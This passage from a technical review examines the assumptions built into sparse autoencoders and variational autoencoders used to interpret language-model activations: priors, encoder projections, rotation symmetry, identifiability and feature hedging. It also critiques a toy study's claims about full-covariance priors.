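They also found that up to 80% of the variance in an activation lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. This suggests strong dependence between tokens, but the projection uses the current activation to choose the weights, so this figure doesn't measure how well context alone predicts the activation. Any 500 vectors would capture some of the variance, so it also has to be compared with a baseline, which they plot.

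These results contradict the prior, but data can override a prior. The activations already carry information about context, so a "French text" latent can stay active through a whole French paragraph, even though the independent prior means the loss doesn't encourage this. The fixed K in TopK is a stricter limit because it applies regardless of the data.

Lubana and colleagues prove that when K is too small, an SAE has to use different sets of latents for nearby activations to keep the error low. Any fixed set of K latents can produce reconstructions in only K dimensions, so if the activations close to x vary in m independent directions and K is less than m, one set cannot follow all the variation. Two very similar activations can then appear to have different features. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this may explain feature splitting, in which several latents divide up what looks like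 a single feature.

The condition in their main text is K ≤ m, but the proof in the appendix uses K < m. The argument also holds only if the neighborhood is large compared with the permitted error, because a single set can reconstruct a tiny neighborhood well enough. They do not measure m directly, so we don't know how often a typical K is too small.

Temporal Feature Analysis, their alternative to the ordinary SAE, splits each activation into a context-related part and a remainder. An attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into a "predictive" code, using the current activation to set the attention weights. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE then encodes the remainder as a "novel" code. Both codes share one dictionary, but only the novel code has to be sparse, so only that code is independent across tokens under the prior.

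They trained this model on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. Its reconstructions were about as good as those of a BatchTopK SAE: the normalized error was 0.139 for both on web text, 0.139 against 0.152 on stories, and 0.152 against 0.149 on computer code. They then separated the slowly and quickly changing parts of the activations in a story and measured how similar each code was to each part, on a scale from 0 to 1:

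| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictive code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

In 50 synthetic stories, the predictive codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens belonged to the same event. Some of this similarity follows from the design, because the codes are built from context and neighboring tokens share most of their context.

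An intervention gave stronger evidence. The researchers placed words on a 3 × 3 grid and gave the language model a long random walk between neighboring words, from which it learned to predict plausible next steps. They then replaced the final token's representation with that of another word on the grid. With the predictive code, the model's predictions changed as the grid implied for four of the nine words. The other codes did not allow such edits.

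The method has drawbacks. The predictive code is dense, using about 2,000 latents, and the readable individual latents the paper presents come from the novel code. The two codes also compete during training. On Llama, the novel code often dominated until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK, and the method worked less well in a deeper layer. They acknowledge that the remainder may not be independent across tokens either. The improvement also came from a new encoder, so it is not yet evidence for a prior with correlations across tokens. They suggest building the temporal assumption into the sparsity penalty as future work.

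### Encoders as projections

The encoder also builds in assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a projection. The encoder computes a score for each latent, then moves the list of scores to the nearest point in an allowed set. ReLU allows every code without negative values, while TopK allows only those with at most K active latents. The scores (2, −1, 0.5) become (2, 0, 0.5) under ReLU and (2, 0, 0) under TopK with K = 1. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a step function, which is also a projection once its input is shifted.

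The allowed set affects where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to one concept alone only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. This condition is called linear separability.

A TopK latent is active when its score is among the K largest. If the scores have no offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score without changing their order, so only the activation's direction determines which latents are active. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in angle. Its fixed K also suits concepts that all need the same number of latents. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a companion article, calls such assumptions "implicit data priors", although they are limits on the encoder and not probability distributions.

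Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an SAE with fewer of these limits. It scores each latent by the distance between the activation and a learned point, then projects the scores onto non-negative codes that sum to 1. The number of active latents can vary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the underlying choice as between directions and points. Non-negative combinations of directions can extend without limit, but mixtures of points stay within the shape the points enclose.

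The first experiment used six clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart and alternated between distances of 1 and 3 from the center. Each inner cluster lay inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so no straight line could separate it from the rest. The researchers scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent responds to every member of a concept and to nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

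TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters even though their directions were well separated, so separation by angle was not enough for it to find the concepts. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the latents varied in quality, since the best TopK latent isolated the outer cluster quite well.

In another experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for each cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

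The researchers also trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned an artificial grammar, and on DINOv2, an image model. SpaDE's best latents perfectly matched the grammar's parts of speech and four of the ten image classes, including French horns and gas pumps. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower on the parts of speech.

These experiments support the claim that the encoder affects which concepts an SAE can isolate, but Hindupur and colleagues considered only mutually exclusive concepts. For example, a word in a given sentence is either a noun or a verb. In superposition, an activation contains many features at once, so SpaDE's success on separate clusters may not carry over.

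### What changing the prior cannot fix

The penalty and the encoder explain different failures. ReLU with L1 and JumpReLU have different effective priors, and only the Laplace prior causes shrinkage. But their latents are active in regions of the same shape, and both failed on the inner cluster. A different penalty would not have helped, because no choice of weights lets one of these latents isolate that cluster. JumpReLU and TopK have effective priors that are alike except that TopK fixes the number of active latents, yet their latents are active in regions of different shapes. Shrinkage and independence across tokens come from the loss, not from the shape of these regions.

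The same limit applies to a V-SAE. Its prior influences which weights the encoder learns, but not which functions the encoder can compute. If the encoder produces the means with one linear layer and a ReLU, each mean is positive only on one side of a flat boundary, for any Σ.

Researchers should therefore build different kinds of knowledge about features into different parts of the model. Σ can express that two features tend to occur together. If a feature is recognizable only by how far its activations lie from the center, the encoder has to change. If a feature needs several dimensions, a code that switches whole blocks of latents on and off may suit it better. If a feature persists from one token to the next, neither the usual prior nor the usual encoder can use this, because both treat each token separately.

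## What does an isotropic Gaussian prior assume, and can it separate features?

The isotropic prior N(0, I) makes the latents independent of one another, but its density at a code z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the code's length and not on its direction. Researchers have often justified the prior by the independence of the latents, which looks like the right assumption for separating features.

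The Herschel–Maxwell theorem shows that a Gaussian with equal variances is the only distribution that has independent coordinates and is the same in every direction. Codes drawn from N(0, I) are also dense. A typical draw of 2,048 latents has about 650 with an absolute value above 1 and none that are exactly 0.

### Rotating the code

Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. If z follows N(0, I), then Rz follows N(0, I) as well. Now rotate every code from z to Rz, and replace the dictionary W with WRᵀ. The reconstructions stay the same, because

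(WRᵀ)(Rz) = Wz

The KL term also stays the same, because rotation doesn't change the length of the posterior mean or the trace and determinant of the posterior covariance. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that the ELBO has this symmetry for any prior that is unchanged by rotation. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proves it for every value of β. Both proofs need an encoder that can output posteriors with correlated dimensions, because a rotated posterior usually has them.

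The symmetry matters because rotation destroys the meaning of individual latents. Rolínek and colleagues describe a model of faces with separate latents for face direction, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, every latent mixes all three properties, yet the model reconstructs faces exactly as well as before.

### Probabilistic PCA

With a linear decoder and no sparsity rule, we can compute the evidence p(x) exactly. If the activations have mean zero,

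p(x) = N(0, WWᵀ + s²I)

where s² is the decoder's noise variance. This is probabilistic principal component analysis, which Tipping and Bishop introduced in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and the probabilistic version recovers the space they span by fitting a latent-variable model.

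The dictionary enters p(x) only through WWᵀ, so the model can fit nothing about the activations except their covariance. The best-fitting dictionary is

W = U(L − s²I)^½ R

where the columns of U are the principal directions with the largest variances, the diagonal matrix L holds those variances, and R is any rotation. Two sets of activations with the same covariance therefore lead to the same dictionaries, even if one set is a smooth Gaussian cloud and the other consists of sparse features.

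A feature that is off for most tokens and strong for a few is far from Gaussian, so the activations contain evidence about its direction. Sparse coding and independent component analysis (ICA) use this evidence, but a model with an isotropic Gaussian prior and a linear decoder can't. ICA recovers independent signals from linear mixtures of them, as long as no more than one signal is Gaussian.

### Why trained VAEs prefer some directions anyway

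The rotation R is arbitrary in probabilistic PCA but not in an ordinary VAE, because the usual encoder gives each latent its own independent noise. With a linear decoder, the true posterior has covariance

s²(WᵀW + s²I)⁻¹

If two columns of W point in similar directions, their latents are negatively correlated in this posterior, because a higher value of one can make up for a lower value of the other. An encoder with independent latents can't represent that correlation. It can match the true posterior only if WᵀW is diagonal, meaning the columns are perpendicular.

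The ELBO therefore rises as the columns become perpendicular, even though the evidence doesn't change. Lucas and colleagues prove that if the principal directions all have different variances, the columns of the best linear VAE are those directions, up to order, sign and length.

Rolínek and colleagues explain the same effect through noise. Noise in a latent adds to the squared error in proportion to the squared length of its column, but the KL term penalizes low noise. They treat this as a fixed amount of precision to divide among the latents, and work through a decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths are 50 and 3, so the best division gives the first latent much less noise than the second. The resulting error is 24.5, in units that depend on the fixed amount of precision. Rotating the latents by 45° changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5. Noise in either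 latent now adds substantially to the error, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4. For a given amount of precision, the error depends on the product of the column lengths, and among all rotations this product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular.

For nonlinear decoders, their proof covers only the decoder's local behavior and a simplified loss, so they also tested the effect on dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes with known position, size and rotation. They scored from 0 to 1 how well single latents matched single properties. A VAE with independent posterior noise scored 0.33 on average. The same model with a full posterior covariance scored 0.12, about the same as the 0.09 for an autoencoder with no noise. The full-covariance model's decoder was also almost as far from having perpendicular columns as a random decoder.

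*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) replaces the approximate argument for nonlinear decoders with an exact equation that relates the posterior covariance to the decoder's slopes and curvature, averaged over the posterior. Independent noise makes the combined average diagonal, but the slopes at any particular point need not be perpendicular. Allen suggests that this may explain why VAEs only sometimes separate properties.

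### Two features become a sum and a difference

Perpendicular columns are a poor match for features that overlap. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and contain two independent features, with directions (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which are 60° apart. Each feature is absent from 96% of tokens. When it is present, its strength is 5 or −5 with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 1. (Real features are often only positive, but a mean of zero keeps the arithmetic short.)

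The activations then have variance 1.5 along the horizontal axis, variance 0.5 along the vertical axis, and no correlation between the two. The principal directions are therefore the axes themselves. The horizontal axis is the direction of the *sum* of the two feature directions, and the vertical axis is the direction of their *difference*. If a₁ and a₂ are the feature strengths and the decoder noise is small, a linear VAE learns the latents

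z₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and z₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2

up to order and sign. For three kinds of token this gives:

| Features present | Activation | Learned latents |
|---|---|---|
| First feature at 5 | (4.33, 2.50) | (3.54, 3.54) |
| Second feature at 5 | (4.33, −2.50) | (3.54, −3.54) |
| Both at 5 | (8.66, 0) | (7.07, 0) |

Both latents respond to both features. The latents are uncorrelated but not independent, since whenever the first is 3.54, the second is either 3.54 or −3.54. A Gaussian model cannot capture this dependence, because it uses only the covariance.

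In this example, the L1 penalty correctly favors the features over the principal directions. With columns of length 1, it averages 0.40 if the columns point along the features and 0.54 if they point along the principal directions.

How strongly the linear VAE's objective favours the wrong dictionary depends on the angle θ between the features. The dictionary with the true directions fits the covariance equally well, and scores worse only because the encoder's independent noise approximates its posterior less well. When the decoder noise is small, this penalty is −log sin θ nats per token, which is 0.14 nats at 60° but only 0.004 at 85°. If the features are exactly perpendicular and equally strong, no rotation has an advantage.

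PCA can approximate features that are almost perpendicular and differ clearly in variance. For example, if two features are 85° apart and have variances of 4 and 1, the first principal direction lies about 2° from the stronger feature and the second lies about 7° from the weaker one. However, PCA orders its directions by variance, not meaning, and many features in a language model could have similar variances.

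Allen doesn't regard the loss of the original directions as a failure. If the data come from a Gaussian model, every rotation of the true code explains them equally well, and only the principal directions are a property of the data. This is correct for Gaussian data, but researchers who train SAEs want the directions that the language model uses. If the language model's features are sparse, those directions can be distinguished from their rotations using the data.

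### The search for disentangled representations

Researchers studied the same problem in images under the name "disentanglement". A representation is disentangled if each latent follows one underlying factor, such as the position or size of an object. *Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) introduced the coefficient β and reported better separation than earlier methods. Burgess and colleagues attributed the effect to the limited capacity of the code, but many researchers also credited the independent prior.

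The argument for the prior starts from the mismatch between the pooled codes q(z) and the prior. When the latents are independent under the prior, this mismatch splits into two parts:

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…) + Σ KL(q(zᵢ) ‖ p(zᵢ))

The first part, called the total correlation, measures how strongly the latents depend on one another. The second compares each latent separately with the prior. A higher β penalizes the total correlation more heavily, and several later methods penalize it directly.

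Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer argue in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) that pressure towards independence is not enough to separate factors. Normalizing flows, which are generative models built from invertible steps, face the same penalty on total correlation but do not normally disentangle. To test whether the encoder's noise matters in VAEs, they replaced its independent Gaussian distribution with a more flexible one and kept the prior and the rest of the β-VAE the same. They measured the mutual information gap, which compares how informative the best and second-best latents are about a factor. Over ten runs, the average gap fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites, and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3DShapes, a set of images of colored objects. So at least part of the separation came from the encoder, as the linear theory predicts.

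#### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proves that no method can guarantee disentanglement from the data alone. Its theorem states that, for any prior with at least two independent latents, infinitely many invertible functions f leave the distribution of the code z unchanged but make every coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z.

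Rotating the latents mixes them but leaves an N(0, I) prior unchanged. For another independent prior, we can get the same effect by converting each latent to a standard Gaussian, rotating the result, and converting it back. A decoder that first undoes the mixing generates exactly the same data from the mixed code, so a learning method that uses only the data can't determine which of the two codes is the true one.

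The theorem applies less broadly to a V-SAE, because its construction requires a decoder that can undo f. A linear decoder can undo only linear functions, and no linear function can mix independent non-Gaussian latents without changing their joint distribution. With a linear decoder, the construction therefore works for Gaussian priors but not for Laplace priors.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases that suit the data, not that it is hopeless in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that the theorem doesn't account for and that could lead a model towards the true factors.

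To see how well existing biases worked, they trained more than 12,000 models with 10 latents each. The models covered six methods, seven sets of images, six strengths of regularization and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting often beat one with a better setting because of its seed.

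Researchers also had no reliable way to pick the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues chose a setting because it had scored well once, then compared it with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same data and metric, but only 54.9% of the time, barely better than chance, when both were different.

They also found that stronger regularization generally made the *sampled* latents less correlated, but made the latent *means* more correlated in all but one of the methods they compared. This matters for V-SAEs because researchers usually interpret the means, so a penalty can appear to work during training while the means become more entangled.

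#### Changing the prior

Mathieu and colleagues drew a different lesson from the rotation symmetry. They separate two goals: the posteriors of different data points should overlap by a suitable amount, and the pooled codes should match a prior that has the desired structure. For Gaussian priors and posteriors, they show that training with β is equivalent, after rescaling the latents, to training an ordinary VAE with an extra term

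((β − 1)/2) log det S

where S is the posterior covariance. When β exceeds 1, this term rewards noise and increases overlap. It has no preferred axes, so β alone can't tell the model which directions to use.

Experiments on dSprites compared N(0, I) with other priors, using 100 trained networks for each setting. With N(0, I), raising β did not improve disentanglement. Gaussian priors with a different variance for each latent gave better disentanglement scores at the same reconstruction quality, especially when the model learned the variances. Independent Student-t priors, which allow more extreme values than a Gaussian, also improved the scores but made reconstruction slightly worse. The gain was smaller for the priors that allowed the most extreme values. The scores varied greatly between runs.

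Allen, by contrast, found that separation on dSprites generally increased with β when the posterior noise was independent, but showed no clear trend when it was not. The studies scored separation differently, and Allen averaged only five runs per setting, so it is unclear how much their results conflict.

*Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports a similar benefit from learning the prior. In many attempts, the standard VAE never disentangled the factors, but a model with a learned prior did. The paper suggests that unequal variances may have broken the rotation symmetry.

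Unequal variances, however, give the same best achievable loss as N(0, I), because the encoder and decoder can cancel them by rescaling each latent without changing the KL term. Any benefit must therefore come from how they affect training. A Student-t prior differs more fundamentally, because no rescaling turns it into a Gaussian.

In reply to the impossibility theorem, Mathieu and colleagues point out that two models can generate the same data but have different ELBOs. Encoder noise forces nearby codes to represent similar data, so a smooth code can have a higher ELBO than a scrambled one. They name the isotropic Gaussian prior as an important exception, because rotating a code leaves it just as smooth.

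Changing the prior may not change the codes. Miao, Mathieu and colleagues (2021), in *On Incorporating Inductive Biases into VAEs*, observe that the prior acts only by regularizing the encoder, and that this regularization competes with reconstruction. They keep an N(0, I) prior on an intermediate variable y and compute the code as z = g(y), choosing g to produce the desired structure. The prior on z therefore need not be an isotropic Gaussian, and the assumption about structure is built into g, which every code must pass through.

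### When can a model recover the true features?

A model is identifiable if only one set of parameters can produce a given distribution of data. In practice, researchers allow harmless differences, such as in the order and scale of the latents. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that a VAE with a flexible decoder is not identifiable under any fixed prior, Gaussian or not.

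Their solution is to use a prior p(z|u) that depends on an observed auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, the time, or earlier data points. The latents are independent given u. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner had already used such variables in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), where they trained a classifier to distinguish true pairs of x and u from pairs with a randomized u. Khemakhem and colleagues brought the idea into VAEs. If u changes the distributions of the latents in sufficiently varied ways, the model can recover each latent up to a transformation of its own values. If u changes only their means, the recovered latents may still be linear mixtures of the true ones.

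The two features 60° apart show why this works, even with Gaussian latents. Suppose that in English text both have variance 1, while in French text the first has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. Without noise, the covariance matrices of the activations are

C_English = WWᵀ and C_French = W diag(4, 1) Wᵀ

Rotating W leaves the English covariance unchanged but usually changes the French one. The eigenvectors of C_French C_English⁻¹ are the columns of W, which in this example are (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Comparing the two languages therefore recovers features that can't be recovered from either covariance alone. However, the encoder must allow correlated posteriors, because independent noise would still pull the columns towards a right angle.

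Simon and colleagues avoid auxiliary variables by assuming that each factor changes the data in a direction perpendicular to the effects of all the others. Under further technical conditions, they prove that independent factors are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian. Factors that depend on one another are also identifiable if every combination of their values can occur. They trained 720 normalizing flows in tests with 3, 6 and 9 factors. The unconstrained flows fitted the data but failed to recover the factors, while those with a penalty on overlapping effects often recovered them almost perfectly.

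This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. The theorem rules out recovery without an inductive bias, and assuming that features have perpendicular effects is a strong inductive bias. That assumption is wrong in superposition, because some feature directions have to overlap.

### Wide dictionaries of activations

The identifiability results of Khemakhem, Allen and Simon and their colleagues all assume no more latents than data dimensions, but an SAE usually has many more. The rotation symmetry holds for any number of latents, and superposition makes its consequences worse.

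The toy network described earlier stored five features in two dimensions, as the corners of a pentagon. If the features are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance of the activations is 2.5 times the identity matrix. Probabilistic PCA uses only this covariance, which has no preferred direction, so two perpendicular columns of any orientation fit it perfectly. But if the features are sparse, most activations that are not at the center lie on one of five lines, and a method that uses more than the covariance can find those lines.

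Changing the encoder noise does not solve the problem. With a full posterior covariance, the loss is the same for every rotation, and independent noise again limits the number of columns to one per dimension.

SAEs commonly require every dictionary column to have length 1. A rotation usually changes the column lengths, so this rule excludes most rotations, and the usual PCA result no longer applies. The Gaussian prior can still distort the directions. For the two features 60° apart, with no sparsity rule and a small β, the loss is lowest when the columns are about 74° apart. This is closer to the true angle than 90° is, but both latents still respond to both features.

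The other is the sparsity rule, which breaks the symmetry much more strongly. A ReLU encoder can't output the −3.54 that the rotated code needs for the second feature. When only one feature is active, TopK with K = 1 can reconstruct it perfectly if the columns follow the features. If the columns follow the sum and difference, TopK has to drop one of the two latents, which leaves a squared error of 6.25 out of 25, so reconstruction error alone favors the true directions.

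A V-SAE that combines N(0, I) with ReLU or TopK can therefore separate features, but this would not show that the prior helped. The right comparison is with an SAE that has the same sparsity rule but no prior, and researchers have used this comparison to test the isotropic prior on language models.

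## What does a full-covariance prior add?

A full-covariance prior N(0, Σ) gives every pair of latents its own correlation. Σ contains 528 free parameters for 32 latents and about 2.1 million for 2,048. Researchers can choose these values in advance or learn them together with the dictionary. Learning them means nobody has to guess which features occur together, but a linear decoder can reproduce the effect of any covariance without a full-covariance prior.

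### Moving the covariance into the dictionary

Every covariance matrix factors as Σ = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. To draw a code z from N(0, Σ), we can draw e from N(0, I) and set z = Le. The decoder then outputs

Wz = W(Le) = (WL)e

The prior N(0, Σ) with dictionary W generates the same distribution of activations as the prior N(0, I) with dictionary WL, where Σ = LLᵀ. Suppose the columns for "French text" and "mentions Paris" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their latents have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. The columns of WL are then (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6). The latents are now independent, but the first column contains both directions, so the activations have the same covariance as before.

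Roweis and Ghahramani (1999), in *A Unifying Review of Linear Gaussian Models*, pointed out this redundancy for a family of models that includes PCA and factor analysis. The evidence is

p(x) = N(0, WΣWᵀ + s²I)

which contains W and Σ only in combination, so no amount of data can separate them. The argument fails if a ReLU or TopK acts on the code before it reaches the dictionary, because ReLU(Le) is not the same as L ReLU(e).

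The KL term also stays the same if we rewrite the posterior in terms of e. But independent noise on z, with covariance S, becomes noise on e with covariance L⁻¹S(L⁻¹)ᵀ, which is usually correlated. In a linear model, a full-covariance prior therefore changes only the kind of noise the encoder can use. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) gives the encoder correlated noise directly, by multiplying independent noise by a learned matrix C that is the same for every data point. With a linear decoder and the prior N(0, I), setting C = L⁻¹ gives the same model as the prior N(0, Σ).

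### The rotations come back

With an isotropic prior, the encoder's independent noise ties the dictionary to the principal directions. A learned covariance removes this effect. Allen gives the precision of the exact posterior under N(0, I) as I + WᵀW/s². Under N(0, Σ) it becomes

Λ + WᵀW/s²

Independent noise matches this posterior exactly if the off-diagonal entries are zero. With an isotropic prior, they are zero only when the columns are perpendicular, but a learned Λ can cancel the overlap between two columns.

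We can check this by hand for two latents. The following is a derivation, and it assumes a linear decoder with no sparsity rule. Suppose two independent features, 60° apart and each with variance 2, produce the activations. Before noise, the activations have variance 3 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis. Let the decoder noise have variance 1. Each of these dictionaries fits the covariance perfectly with a suitable Σ:

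| Dictionary columns | Angle | Off-diagonal entry of Λ | Overlap, WᵀW/s² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1): principal directions | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (3, −2) | 79° | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5): true features | 60° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The principal directions and the pair (1, 1) and (3, −2) both reach the highest possible ELBO. Any pair of the form (a, b) and (3b, −2a) does too, so the first column can point in any direction. The true dictionary is not in this family, and its ELBO is 0.06 nats per token lower.

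With k latents and at least as many dimensions, the family has k(k − 1)/2 free angles, or 496 for 32 latents. This is the rotational freedom that the isotropic model had before independent noise removed it. The learned covariance mostly frees the orientation of the dictionary, while the angles between columns are still constrained. If the noise variance in the example is 0.1 instead of 1, every pair of columns in the family is within 2° of perpendicular.

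Fixing each column's length at 1 does not help here, because a learned Σ can compensate by adjusting the variance of each latent.

Allen trained linear VAEs that had the same freedom for a different reason, a full-covariance posterior. These VAEs fitted the data as well as VAEs with independent noise, but their latents corresponded to arbitrary directions.

A learned covariance allows a linear decoder to have more columns than dimensions, which an isotropic Gaussian prior rules out. In the pentagon example, five independent features share two dimensions, each feature has variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. Under N(0, I), independent encoder noise lowers the ELBO of this dictionary by 2.7 nats per token. A learned Σ can reduce that loss to zero by giving neighboring latents a correlation of 0.28 and the others −0.74. But a rotated pentagon, or two perpendicular columns, would score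 equally well. And since the true features are independent, these correlations reflect only the angles between the columns, so researchers can't use a learned Σ to tell which features occur together.

### Fixing the covariance in advance

A covariance that researchers fix before training can't adapt to the dictionary, so it does favor particular columns. Suppose the French and Paris directions are perpendicular and their latents have a correlation of 0.8. When the decoder noise is small, the three priors lead to different results:

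- The isotropic prior favors the sum and the difference of the two directions, which is wrong.
- A prior with the correlation fixed at 0.8 favors the true directions.
- A prior with a learned covariance fits every perpendicular pair equally well.

This is the best case for a correlated prior, but its success depends on the assumed correlation being right. If the same activations came from two uncorrelated features about 37° apart, the fixed prior would still favor perpendicular columns.

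Researchers would probably also struggle to choose a full covariance in practice. They would need to set a value for each of the roughly 2.1 million pairs among 2,048 latents before training, when no latent yet stands for any particular feature.

### The June 2025 toy study

The paper that proposed the V-SAE tested it on synthetic data with six patterns of correlation. The data for each pattern came from 10,000 codes drawn from a Gaussian, which were multiplied by a true dictionary before noise was added. An SAE with an L1 penalty and a variational model, each with 32 latents, were then trained on the data. The variational model had a two-layer encoder with 64 hidden units, a linear decoder and β = 1, and trained for 200 passes through the data.

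| Case | SAE error | Variational error | SAE active latents | Variational active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: two perpendicular directions, variance ratio 1 to 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 8 | 12 |
| 2: two directions 45° apart, equal variance | 0.020 | 0.014 | 8 | 12 |
| 3: three features, all correlations 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 10 | 14 |
| 4: three features, all correlations −0.8 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 10 | 13 |
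| 5: correlated and anticorrelated groups | 0.028 | 0.020 | 11 | 14 |
| 6: random covariance matrix | 0.032 | 0.025 | 12 | 15 |

The results don't support the researchers' conclusion that the variational model can restore true features where SAEs struggle, or their conclusion that a learned covariance outperforms an unstructured prior.

The tables compare an SAE with a variational model and don't compare the isotropic and full-covariance priors. The study describes both priors but reports only one set of variational results, and its sample reconstructions for the variational model come from the isotropic prior. The summary also attributes the results to a fixed correlation of 0.8, whereas the method section describes a learned matrix. It is therefore unclear which prior produced the results in the tables.

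The variational model's error was 22% to 33% lower, but it used 25% to 50% more active latents. The write-up calls the model's sparsity "comparable or higher", although its codes were less sparse in every case. More active latents usually reduce the error, and the L1 penalty adds error through shrinkage, so an SAE with a weaker penalty might have done just as well.

No score measures whether either model found the true features. The activity counts give some reason to doubt that they did, since cases 1 and 2 had only two features to find, but the models used 8 and 12 latents at a time.

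The question could not have been settled from the data anyway, because with Gaussian codes the covariance is the only thing to learn from. In case 2, two directions 45° apart produce the same ellipse as two perpendicular features with variances of 1.71 and 0.29, so no method could recover the 45° angle from the data. Case 4 is impossible as described, because if three features of variance 1 all had correlations of −0.8 with one another, the variance of their sum would be negative (3 − 4.8 = −1.8).

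In case 6 the KL term was 6.4, which the researchers took as a sign that the prior was active but not too strong. This shows that the code had not collapsed, but not how much of the KL term came from information in the code and how much from mismatch with the prior.

### Low error does not mean correct features

Other synthetic tests do measure whether a model recovers the true features, and they show that it can reconstruct well without finding them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, although a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

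*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. It also uses a covariance matrix, but in a way that suits sparse features. It draws correlated Gaussian values, one per feature, and switches a feature on only if its value exceeds a threshold. The correlations therefore affect which features are on, and a separate draw sets how strong each one is.

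Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored SAEs by the average cosine similarity between dictionary columns and their matched true directions, and by F1, which measures how well each latent detects its feature. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. Some of this gap may arise because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents. This was deliberate, to imitate real SAEs, which probably have fewer latents than the language model has features. With more correlated features, the SAEs explained more variance but their F1 fell slightly. A comparison based only on reconstruction error, like the one in the toy study, would show this as an improvement.

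In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE on data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 are active on average, but limited it to 5 active latents. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the true dictionary and the same limit. They also prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum, so training moves away from it. Each trained latent mixes in a positive amount of every feature that tends to occur with its own, and a negative amount of every feature that tends not to.

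But with the limit set to 11 active latents, an ordinary SAE learned all 50 features exactly, without being given their correlations. So correlation alone doesn't necessarily prevent an SAE from recovering the features. It causes problems when the SAE has too few active latents or too few latents overall, or when the features form a hierarchy.

### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with too few latents. In feature hedging, a latent that should represent one feature also includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

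The simplest case has one latent and two perpendicular features. The first is active on 25% of inputs. The second is active on 5%, and only when the first is active. A latent that represents only the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.05. The best single direction is (0.97, 0.23), which reduces the error to 0.038 by including some of the second feature. The trained SAE learned almost the same direction, with the second feature contributing about a quarter as much as the first.

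A stronger L1 penalty did not help here, because including the second feature never makes the latent fire more often. It did help when the second feature could also occur alone. When the features were anticorrelated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the L1 penalty made no difference. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it learned both correctly, whether the features were correlated or anticorrelated.

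To look for hedging in a language model, they added 64 latents to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and continued training. If the old columns had included parts of features that now had their own latents, the old columns should move along the new ones. This movement was larger than expected by chance at every SAE size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much larger in the smaller SAEs. For example, when a new latent represented links to CSS files in web pages, the old latent that changed most was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

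A correlated prior can't fix hedging, because Σ relates only latents that exist, and the cause is a missing latent.

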